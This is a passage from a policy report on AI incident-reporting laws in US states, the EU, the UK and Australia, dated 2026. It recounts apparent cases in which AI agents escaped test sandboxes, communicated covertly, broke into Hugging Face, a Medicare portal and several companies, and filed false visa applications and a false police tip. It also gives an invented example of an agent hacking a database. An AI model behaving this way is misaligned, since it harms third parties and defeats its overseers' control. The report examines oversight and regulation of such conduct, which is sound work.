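- In New York, they go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.
- In Illinois, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, they go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

A report need only give the date, explain why the event qualifies and describe it in a "short and plain statement." Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, list what an official would still want to know, such as how well the company had secured its test environment, how long it took to notice the problem and whether it had seen earlier warning signs. They recommend giving agencies the power to investigate and to specify what reports must contain. New York has gone partway by letting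 its office issue regulations that require more information, including what happened after an incident.

All three states exempt the reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Officials may share individual reports with other parts of government. Confidentiality should make companies more candid, but outside researchers will not be able to check whether a company has explained an incident correctly.

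The fines are small for large frontier developers, the only companies that can face them. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can fine up to $3 million for repeat violations. A startup with $100 million in revenue that trained a powerful enough model would have to report an incident, but California's attorney general could not use SB 53 to fine it for failing to do so.

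A federal standard could later replace much of the state reporting. All three laws let a developer comply by following a federal rule that state officials have designated as at least equivalent. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also required independent audits.

### How SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence

SB 53 is unusual among AI laws because one of its main purposes is to help legislators decide what to do next. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" that closely resembles Collingridge's. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by generating evidence while companies keep developing and releasing models.

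California's approach is to "trust but verify," as outlined in an earlier California report on frontier AI. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise. Each large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them.

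The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers, to help the state verify what companies claim. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries may be more useful than the incident reports because they cover models the public has never seen and are required even if no one has been hurt.

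Legislators seem less likely to learn what they need to know from the incident reports. Because the threshold is so high, California's first annual summary could contain few incidents or none. Legislators would not know whether the models were safe, companies had failed to report, or the worrying events fell outside the definition. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the reports it receives, but does not set up an independent investigation or give the office a specific power to demand a company's logs.

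The law's built-in review is also narrower than it could be. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." The review could change who has to report, but the department doesn't have to consider whether "critical safety incident" is the right test. New York's office has a broader task, since its annual report must include any changes it recommends to the act.

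Singer, Ziosi and colleagues regard SB 53 as a first step and accept that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. In the bill's findings, the legislature also acknowledges that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

### What the US federal government asks for

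AI developers have no general federal duty to report, but some older laws require companies to report particular consequences. Merken and Scarcella explain that publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Every state also requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information.

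In early September 2026, the White House's framework for the most capable models still had no standard for public incident reporting, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The administration changed course on October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had used government and other systems without authorization. A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI) demanded that companies disclose such incidents, as *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported.

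The task force called reporting a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. But Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that its statement mentioned no enforcement mechanism or penalties. Companies also had no established way to comply. Hoefer recounts that the task force assigned someone to design a reporting process only several days later.

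The day after that, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. Three are about reporting: coordinating with the people affected, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The others cover preparation, detection, response and recovery.

The guidance separates control incidents from cybersecurity incidents and near misses. An agent that compromises its operator's controls causes a control incident only if neither the operator nor an attacker told it to act that way. For example, if a criminal tricked an agent into stealing files by hiding instructions on a web page, that would not be a control incident. The distinction is useful because a company may need to change how it trains or contains agents that misbehave on their own, but needs better defenses against attackers if its agents are being tricked.

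The federal definition includes events that cause no harm and applies to models still in testing, so it covers many events that the state laws omit. However, companies can legally ignore the guidance.

### China's faster deadlines

China has had broad rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents since November 2025. A company that operates a network there must report a "relatively major" incident, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information, usually within four hours. The limit is one hour for critical infrastructure. Under separate rules from 2023, providers of generative AI that discover illegal content must stop generating it and tell the authorities. Neither set of rules was designed for autonomous agents, so whether a company must report an agent's misconduct depends mostly on how much damage the agent does or what content it produces.

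### The European and American rules compared

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models | California, New York and Illinois | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 | California: January 2026. New York and Illinois: January 2027 | Demand and voluntary guidance since October 2026 |
| **Who reports** | Providers | Providers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Companies whose models are involved in incidents |
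| **Trigger** | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Incidents involving their models, including control incidents |
| **Deadline** | 2 to 15 days | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | California: 15 days. New York and Illinois: 72 hours. All: 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | "Immediately," with no penalty specified |
| **Recipient** | National market surveillance authority | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | A state office; in Illinois, also the attorney general | Federal officials |
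| **Near misses** | No duty | No clear duty | Only some cases of deception | Included in the voluntary guidance |
| **Publication** | No routine publication | No routine publication | Anonymous yearly summary | Voluntary |
| **Independent investigation** | Not required; the provider investigates | Not required | Not required | Not required |

None of these systems guarantees an independent investigation like those the NTSB carries out after plane crashes, and GovAI criticizes current reporting regimes for this omission. The audits in Illinois, which begin in 2028, come closest. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer and will check whether the developer has followed its safety framework, but will not have to find out why a particular incident happened.

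### An agent enters a database and harms no one

An invented example shows how much the definitions matter. A user in Chicago asks an AI agent to compile rainfall records. The agent runs on an already released model that exceeds every computing threshold. One database, which belongs to a small research company in France, rejects the agent's request. The agent finds a security flaw, enters the database, copies some rainfall figures and leaves. Nobody told it to break in, and it doesn't try to hide what it did. The database contains no personal information, and the research company spends $3,000 checking its systems. The model's developer discovers the break-in a week later, in January 2027.

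| Rule | Must the developer report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 73 | No | A research assistant is not a high-risk system, and the duty has not started |
| EU Article 55 and the code | Unclear | No serious harm, but the code has a deadline for cybersecurity breaches |
| California, New York and Illinois | Almost certainly not | No injury, no catastrophe and no deception of the developer |
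| Federal demand of October 2026 | Apparently yes | It covers incidents involving a company's models, but no penalty was announced |
| Federal guidance | Recommended | The break-in looks like a control incident |
| US investor and data breach laws | No | The loss is trivial and no personal information is involved |
| China's rules | No | The event has no connection with China |

The federal government's demand covers the event most clearly but is also the hardest to enforce. Among the rules with penalties, only Article 55 might apply. A cautious company that had signed the EU's code would probably report the break-in, since it is easy to describe as a cybersecurity breach, but a less cautious one could argue that copying a few rainfall figures was not serious.

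Small changes to the facts would change these answers. If the agent had deleted its logs to deceive the developer, the incident might have met part of the state laws' definition, but the developer would still have to judge whether the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the database had held medical records, American breach laws or their European equivalents might require someone, possibly the research company, to notify the patients. The company might not know that the intruder was an AI agent. If the agent had shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, the developer would probably have to report the incident both in the EU and under the state laws, as a loss of control that caused a death.

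The legal duty is therefore clearest after someone has died, when the government would probably hear about the event anyway. Arnold and Llerena object that the state laws also expect companies to know too much before they report. It would often take an investigation to find out whether an agent deceived its developer, or whether an event points to a greater risk of catastrophe. They would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, along with other unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures.

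A lower threshold would produce many more reports, and an office that receives too many can overlook the important ones, as American car regulators have. Arnold and Llerena suggest reserving urgent reports for the most severe events and letting companies report many others periodically, in some cases as anonymous totals. For agents that enter other people's systems, a quarterly total would be more useful if companies also reported how many tasks their agents had attempted.

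## Did the 2026 AI agent incidents reach regulators?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems or sent false information to public authorities, although nobody had told them to. Governments learned about most of these incidents, often weeks or months late and usually because the developer chose to tell them. No reporting law clearly required any of the disclosures.

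### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the main intrusion to July 11–13. Hugging Face noticed the intruder, stopped it and announced the break-in on July 16, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on July 19. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in the next day and told the public on July 21.

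OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, one of its teams saw a near miss in which agents left messages for one another and used the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal system. Security staff fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let the tests resume, but the leaders in charge did not know how the agents had been communicating.

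### The Australian Medicare portal

On June 19, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. By August 12, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident during a review of billions of test and training runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tips from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the security flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office, the country's AI Safety Institute and its national cybersecurity officials did not hear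 about the incident until nine days after that email.

OpenAI later apologized. It said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation, as Fischer and Presta report.

### Google and Anthropic

Google's Gemini broke into three companies while an outside lab was testing it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

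Anthropic also found that its models had broken into three organizations during tests. It had checked more than 141,000 test runs because of OpenAI's disclosure, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 orgs during tests*.

In October, Anthropic disclosed the 20 visa applications and the false police tip. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that a model filed one application in May and the other 19 in August. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that a model sent the tip, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, while interacting with randomly chosen websites in a test. The police criticized the company for taking about two months to report it.

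| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Three companies | Visa applications | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | OpenAI | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| **When it happened** | July 11–13 | June 19 | Nearly two months before Google told the public | May and August | July |
| **Who noticed** | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| **When the affected party learned** | By July 16, and of OpenAI's role by July 21 | September 11 | Unclear | By October 9 | Early October |
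| **When a regulator or other authority learned** | EU AI Office: by mid-September at the latest | National cyber and AI safety officials: September 19 | Unclear | By October 9 | Early October |
| **Did a law require a report?** | California: no. EU: disputed | No clear duty | No clear duty | No clear duty | No clear duty |
| **Known harm** | Compromised systems and theft of some private data | Theft of some non-public data | Break-ins at three companies | None obvious | A false lead in a murder case |

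### Where the time went

A developer has to notice an incident before it can report it, and noticing usually took longer than reporting:

| Incident | From the event to the developer noticing | From noticing to telling the affected party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 2 days | 10 days |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 83 days |
| Police tip | About two months or more | Roughly one or two weeks | Two to three months |

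Legal deadlines would have shortened only the second of these periods. Suppose OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare breach within 15 days of discovering it, as California requires for critical safety incidents. If it discovered the breach on August 12, it would have had to report it by August 27, two weeks earlier than it did. New York's 72-hour rule could have moved the report up by almost four weeks. Under either deadline, the agent's break-in would still have gone unreported for more than eight weeks.

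Better monitoring of the agents could have saved more time and might have prevented some of the harm, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were active for days. Anthropic's model filed its first visa application about three months before the other 19, so noticing the first one quickly might have stopped the rest.

### Incidents that happened before release

All five incidents in the table happened while someone was testing or training a model. A regulator that monitored only released products, for example by sampling customers' conversations, would have found none of them. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

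An AI agent that can reach the internet is much more likely to hurt the public before it goes on sale than a car on a test track is. Advocates of monitoring often assume that products can't do harm this early. Governments could cover this risk by extending monitoring duties to tests and internal use, without also requiring companies to get approval before release. This would fit the incremental approach, because the incidents have shown where the gap is.

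### Why California did not require a report

California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The damage was also far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

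The closest match is the rule about a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. OpenAI's agents got around its controls, but that isn't always deception. The deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, so someone could argue that it showed such a risk. But a company that didn't want to report the incident would have had a good defense.

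Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames Governor Gavin Newsom's decision two years earlier to veto SB 1047, Wiener's stronger bill. Newsom later signed the narrower SB 53.

### Did the EU's AI Act require a report?

OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office about Hugging Face, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

Part of the disagreement is about whether the AI Act applies to testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, says the Act clearly does not cover development and testing. An unnamed Commission official says it can apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, and that this model did both because Hugging Face has customers in the EU. Both views appear in a Taiwanese news report, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026).

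The official's argument seems more practical, since the exemption is hard to justify once a test has damaged someone else's computers. But it makes the duty to tell the EU depend on whose computers an agent breaks into. If the agents had broken into a company with no European customers, OpenAI might have had no duty to report the same failure.

Which models took part could also matter, because Article 55 applies to models that a company has placed on the market. OpenAI said that the unreleased prototype led the attack and that agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. The case for a duty to report would probably have been weaker if only the prototype had been involved.

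Even if the Act applies, the break-in may not have been a "serious incident." Fischer and Presta note that it arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but they aren't binding. Bastians and Herbosch, however, think that OpenAI had to report the break-in.

### The EU's inquiry

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. The office asked about the providers' compliance in general, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

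The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. It had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November it sent more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

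Both companies had replied by November 24, but the Commission refused to publish the number of incidents. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both, which could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not found that either company broke the law. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue if it finds a violation.

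The Commission might avoid the dispute over incident reports by arguing that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research. That failure would be a separate breach of the Act, although the companies could still argue that their research is exempt.

By early December, more than four months after OpenAI's announcement, the EU had not opened a formal investigation. That is slow compared with the US car safety regulator, which began investigating about a week after a Waymo robotaxi hit a child. But the EU's AI Office could demand answers, a power SB 53 does not specifically give California's Office of Emergency Services.

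### What voluntary disclosure achieved

OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 and let outsiders investigate. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published findings with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They showed that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, when people had thought it was only one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

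The investigation also produced evidence about the cause. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Other developers could use this finding by giving agents an acceptable way to stop, or by watching them more closely when they are stuck.

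One company's disclosure also led to others. Anthropic searched its own tests and found three incidents, and Meta announced a similar one. According to an oversight letter from the office of US Representative Casar, the UK's AI Security Institute revealed in August that agents using an Anthropic model had targeted real people and organizations during a cybersecurity test. A government relying on mandatory reports would have known much less.

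### What it left unanswered

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three outside investigators worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days and concentrated on July 7–13. The warning signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network were mostly outside that period. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

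Companies could also choose which questions to answer. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not said whether anyone noticed unusual activity before July 23. The letter also asked whether anyone had kept network logs of the tests and who was supposed to review them. Without those answers, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic lacked the evidence or had it and failed to review it.

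The disclosures also don't show how often agents misbehave. Anthropic had three incidents in 141,000 test runs, or about 1 in 47,000, but many of those runs may have given the model no opportunity to escape. The rate is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because a cybersecurity test encourages an agent to look for weaknesses. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

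### Changing the reporting laws

In September, GovAI made seven recommendations for the state laws and the EU's rules:

- make companies report near misses;
- cover incidents during training, testing and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it;
- specify which data developers must keep;
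- try out legal protections for companies that report early and candidly; and
- make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do, and share the lessons across the industry.

Several of these would have helped in 2026. Hugging Face knew about the intruder by July 16, but nobody connected it to OpenAI until July 20. If Hugging Face had been able to trace the agents, it could have called OpenAI several days earlier, while the agents were still attacking OpenAI's own network. A rule on keeping data would have resolved at least one of the questions about Anthropic's logs.

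OpenAI has asked for a narrower change. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company called on California in August to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models in training and testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for behavior that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information.

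This would cover the Hugging Face break-in and probably the Medicare one. It would not cover the visa applications or the police tip, because those agents used forms open to anyone. But it would address the delay in noticing incidents, which reporting deadlines do not. It also seems to cover some near misses, since the conduct only has to be capable of compromising information.

### Would legal protection shield careless companies?

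A safe harbor is a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed one for AI developers in 2024, because companies may hide information that could be used against them in court.

A safe harbor could also protect negligent companies. Suppose a company sees its agents escape from a test in May, reports it and keeps running the same test, and in July the agents shut down a hospital's computers. If the report gave the company complete immunity, the hospital would have to pay for damage that the company could have prevented.

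A narrower safe harbor could bar the hospital from using the report itself as evidence, but still let it obtain the company's logs and sue over the decision to continue the test. Legislators could also limit the protection to companies that report within a few days and stop the test until they have fixed the problem. Pilots get similarly conditional protection when they report mistakes to NASA. However, weaker protection gives companies less reason to be candid. Nobody knows how much protection companies need, which is a good reason to begin with a trial program, as GovAI suggests.

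*Responsible Reporting* also describes an incentive that takes nothing away from victims. Developers who join a voluntary reporting program would pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith.

### Would near-miss reports overwhelm regulators?

OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If one run in a million led to a near miss, every billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. A small staff could easily overlook the important ones, as the US car safety regulator did with complaints about General Motors' ignition switches.

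A good definition of a near miss would reduce the number of reports. According to Hoefer, the federal guidance from October counts a near miss only if it created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. METR proposes that companies record incidents systematically and that only the most serious get a deeper investigation. A government could combine these ideas by having companies keep a full record but report only certain cases, such as when an agent reached the internet without permission.

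The behavior OpenAI's team saw in late May would have met that test. With a 15-day deadline, a report would have been due in about mid-June, a month or so before the break-in at Hugging Face. The report might not have prevented anything, because the people who saw the agents' behavior would have had to recognize that it mattered, and the office receiving the report would have needed someone who could understand it. But OpenAI would have had to decide whether the event was serious enough to report, and that might have alerted the leaders who let the tests resume in July.

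## How quickly have governments that chose this approach closed the gaps?

Governments following the incremental approach have closed some gaps in AI law, usually about two to four years after someone in authority first called for a rule, but others remain open. When AI agents broke into outside computers in 2026, no general law in Australia or the UK required the developers to tell anyone. Two months after OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal, Australia promised to change this, but it does not plan to introduce a bill until 2027. A think tank warned the UK about a similar gap in 2024, and the UK still has no law to fill it.

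### The UK promised to look for gaps

In March 2023 the UK's Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Under the plan, existing regulators would apply five principles, such as fairness and transparency, in their own sectors, and there would be no new law at first. Ministers accepted that some problems might fall outside every regulator's remit, so they promised "central functions" through which officials would monitor how well the approach was working, keep a register of AI risks across the economy and look for gaps.

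The plan was close to what supporters of the incremental approach recommend, but it depended heavily on that central work. By February 2024 the government had a team in its technology department assessing AI risks, and it had promised regulators £10 million to build their expertise. techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released* records that a House of Lords committee called for "speedier resourcing" of the central teams and a legal review of liability. Two years later Narayan, the AI minister, had still not seen a single assessment covering all of AI.

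The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found in June 2024 that the technology department had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents. Some regulators collected reports in their own fields, as the medicines regulator does for medical devices, but a fault in a general-purpose model could affect several sectors without any regulator seeing the whole problem. The think tank recommended that the government report incidents in its own use of AI, ask regulators where the worst gaps were, and perhaps try out a small incident database. These steps do not seem to have required an act of Parliament.

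The UK built a respected testing body, now called the AI Security Institute, but gave it no legal power to demand access to models. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release. Rowe notes in *MPs on AI* that companies had agreed to such tests at a UK summit six months earlier. In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the committee still thought that regulating sector by sector was right. It wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if existing law and voluntary commitments proved insufficient.

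### The frontier AI bill that never arrived

Britain's Conservative government said in February 2024 that the most capable models would eventually need binding rules, but that it wanted to understand the risks first. Labour won the election that July. In its first King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, it promised to seek "appropriate legislation" for the developers of the most powerful models.

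No bill followed, and by mid-2025 ministers were considering a larger one that would also deal with copyright, on which AI companies and the creative industries strongly disagree. A short bill about testing would probably have been easier to pass. Delay can thus turn a narrow rule into a broad and controversial one, which the incremental approach is meant to avoid.

In September 2026 a UK government spokesperson said nobody should assume the existing framework would always be sufficient. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reports that any new measures would still have to be based on evidence and address identified risks. OpenAI, which a frontier AI law would cover, had already said it supported binding UK requirements.

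A few weeks later Narayan told an audience at the Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill." He argued that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, partly because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought this was overstated. A developer can legally train a model on material it owns or licenses, and one that uses other material mainly risks a lawsuit from the owners. In any case, British copyright law does little to protect people in the UK from a model trained in the US.

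### A late addition to a cybersecurity bill

In mid-October the government instead proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly aims to protect essential services and their suppliers from cyberattacks. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explains that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to test their models. Companies that refused could face sanctions.

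The clause would apply to developers through their customers. If an energy company used an AI model, for example, the government could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier. This would help with the problem of access to models, nearly two and a half years after the Commons committee described it. But the clause presumably wouldn't cover a chatbot that only teenagers used at home, however harmful it was.

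Smith objects that the government proposed the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which probably left a single day for real scrutiny. Amending a bill already before Parliament fills a gap quickly but gives legislators less time to find mistakes. Smith also fears that more regulation would slow access to new models. GovAI research found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Relying on existing law may therefore have spared the UK some delays, but not most of them, and these figures don't show what caused the delays.

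### Ten gaps in November 2026

On November 18 another Commons committee published a list of ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The table restates the list from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) and adds what a rule to fill each gap would mainly do.

| Gap | What a new rule would mainly do |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms or of when a risk is too high | Set a standard |
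| No legal power to examine models | Produce information |
| No independent check of companies' safety claims | Produce information |
| Too few controls on training, containment and internal use | Restrict companies |
| No duty to provide evidence of safety before release | Restrict companies |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Produce information |
| No power to restrict or halt a model's use | Restrict companies |
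| Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Restrict companies |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Help victims |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Produce information |

A supporter of the incremental approach would not have to accept the whole list. The lack of redress is plainly a legal gap. But the lack of a duty to prove safety before release is a gap only if other laws can't prevent the harm, and supporters would want evidence that they can't.

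The four rules that would produce information are hard to postpone, because a government needs them to find out whether it needs the others. The power to halt a model is also hard to postpone. Officials would use it only after something had gone wrong, but if Parliament had not already granted it, ministers who discovered a dangerous model might have to wait months for a law while people kept using the model.

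The committee doubts that filling gaps will be enough. It thinks five approaches may all be necessary: targeted laws, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

### International agreement first

On November 20 the British government responded to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' call for a dedicated AI law by emphasizing the role of existing regulators. Ten days later Andy Burnham, who had recently become prime minister, told senior MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he wants the G20 group of large economies to agree to a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. It would cover human oversight, transparency and incident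 reporting, independent evaluation, and using AI for beneficial purposes.

A good argument for this order is that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, so the UK can't easily control them alone. If many countries adopted the same definition of an incident, companies would have less paperwork and regulators could compare their data.

But the plan would make the wait much longer. If the G20 reached an agreement in November 2027 and the UK then had to pass a law, a duty to report incidents might not begin until 2028, about four years after the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's warning. California and the EU introduced reporting duties without waiting for a global agreement. Burnham acknowledged that AI might advance too quickly for governments to wait for the summit, and that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill does not fully deal with AI's wider challenges.

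### Australia drops its mandatory guardrails

Australia moved toward a broad AI law and then away from it. In January 2024 its government concluded that existing laws did not do enough to prevent harms from AI. That September it proposed ten mandatory "guardrails", including testing, monitoring after release and record-keeping, for general-purpose models and AI in high-risk settings.

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had reviewed existing laws and found the gaps. The National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the guardrails and relied on existing law. A new AI Safety Institute would watch for emerging risks and advise where the law fell short.

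Six months later, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal. This does not prove that dropping the guardrails was a mistake. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* describes the system as a non-public model doing internet research. The government designed the guardrails mainly for AI that companies supply or use in Australia, so they might not have applied to an American company's unreleased model. A law based on them might not have been in force by June 2026 anyway.

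Australia had also begun to move toward AI-specific law before it knew about the Medicare break-in. On July 16, 2026, the government announced an Office of AI and a set of Australian Standards for AI. *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the government promised protection for creative workers and clear rules for data centers. Six days later, *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (Carolino, 2026) described further priorities that included privacy, workplace safety and automated decisions. The break-in seems to have made runaway agents a much larger part of the move toward AI-specific law.

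### From the Medicare breach to a planned law

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19, 2026 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the government |
| September 24 | The government publishes the terms of a "rapid review" |
| November 10 | The government accepts the review's 18 recommendations and announces a new regulator |
| 2027 | The government plans to introduce a bill |

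For the review, officials examined whether Australia's existing offenses, penalties and reporting rules were adequate for a cyber incident involving AI. They finished in less than seven weeks. The UK had promised this kind of gap analysis in 2023, but on a much broader subject.

Australian law already required firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Parliament that they could choose whether to report break-ins by their own agents. Both companies said they would welcome a duty to report them, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Their support probably made it easier for the government to act quickly on this gap.

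The recommendations are worded cautiously. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several of them. Recommendation 3 is for the government to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behavior and break-ins by agents. Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for companies that disclose them. Recommendation 8 is to consider changes to criminal law.

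The government's own plan is firmer. Companies that develop the most capable models would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- publish safety and security frameworks; and
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

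The new regulator could impose "significant penalties," and the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The regulator would also monitor whether companies comply, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

If Parliament passes the plan, it will cover at least four of the ten gaps on the British list: access to models, independent checks, controls during development, and incident reporting. The government has not announced a power to halt a dangerous model or special safeguards for models that anyone can download.

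### A crime of failing to prevent harm

The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offense. A company would commit it if a model it was responsible for developing engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* describes the offense as a possible world first.

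Such an offense would avoid the main difficulty with hacking laws, which is that nobody intended the agent to break in. Suppose a company's agent enters a clinic's computers and deletes appointments. The company would have a good defense if it had tested the agent, watched its activity and stopped it within minutes, but probably not if it had seen the same agent break into another clinic the week before and changed nothing.

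The offense would still depend on what a court considered "reasonable." There is little settled practice for controlling AI agents, so companies could not be sure in advance what the law required. Australia plans to make companies publish safety frameworks, which could help because prosecutors could point to promises a company had broken. But the risk of prosecution might also tempt companies to promise less.

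Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are too rich for fines to deter them. The review did not go that far, and the government has committed only to considering the options.

### Will the Australian rules fit the problem?
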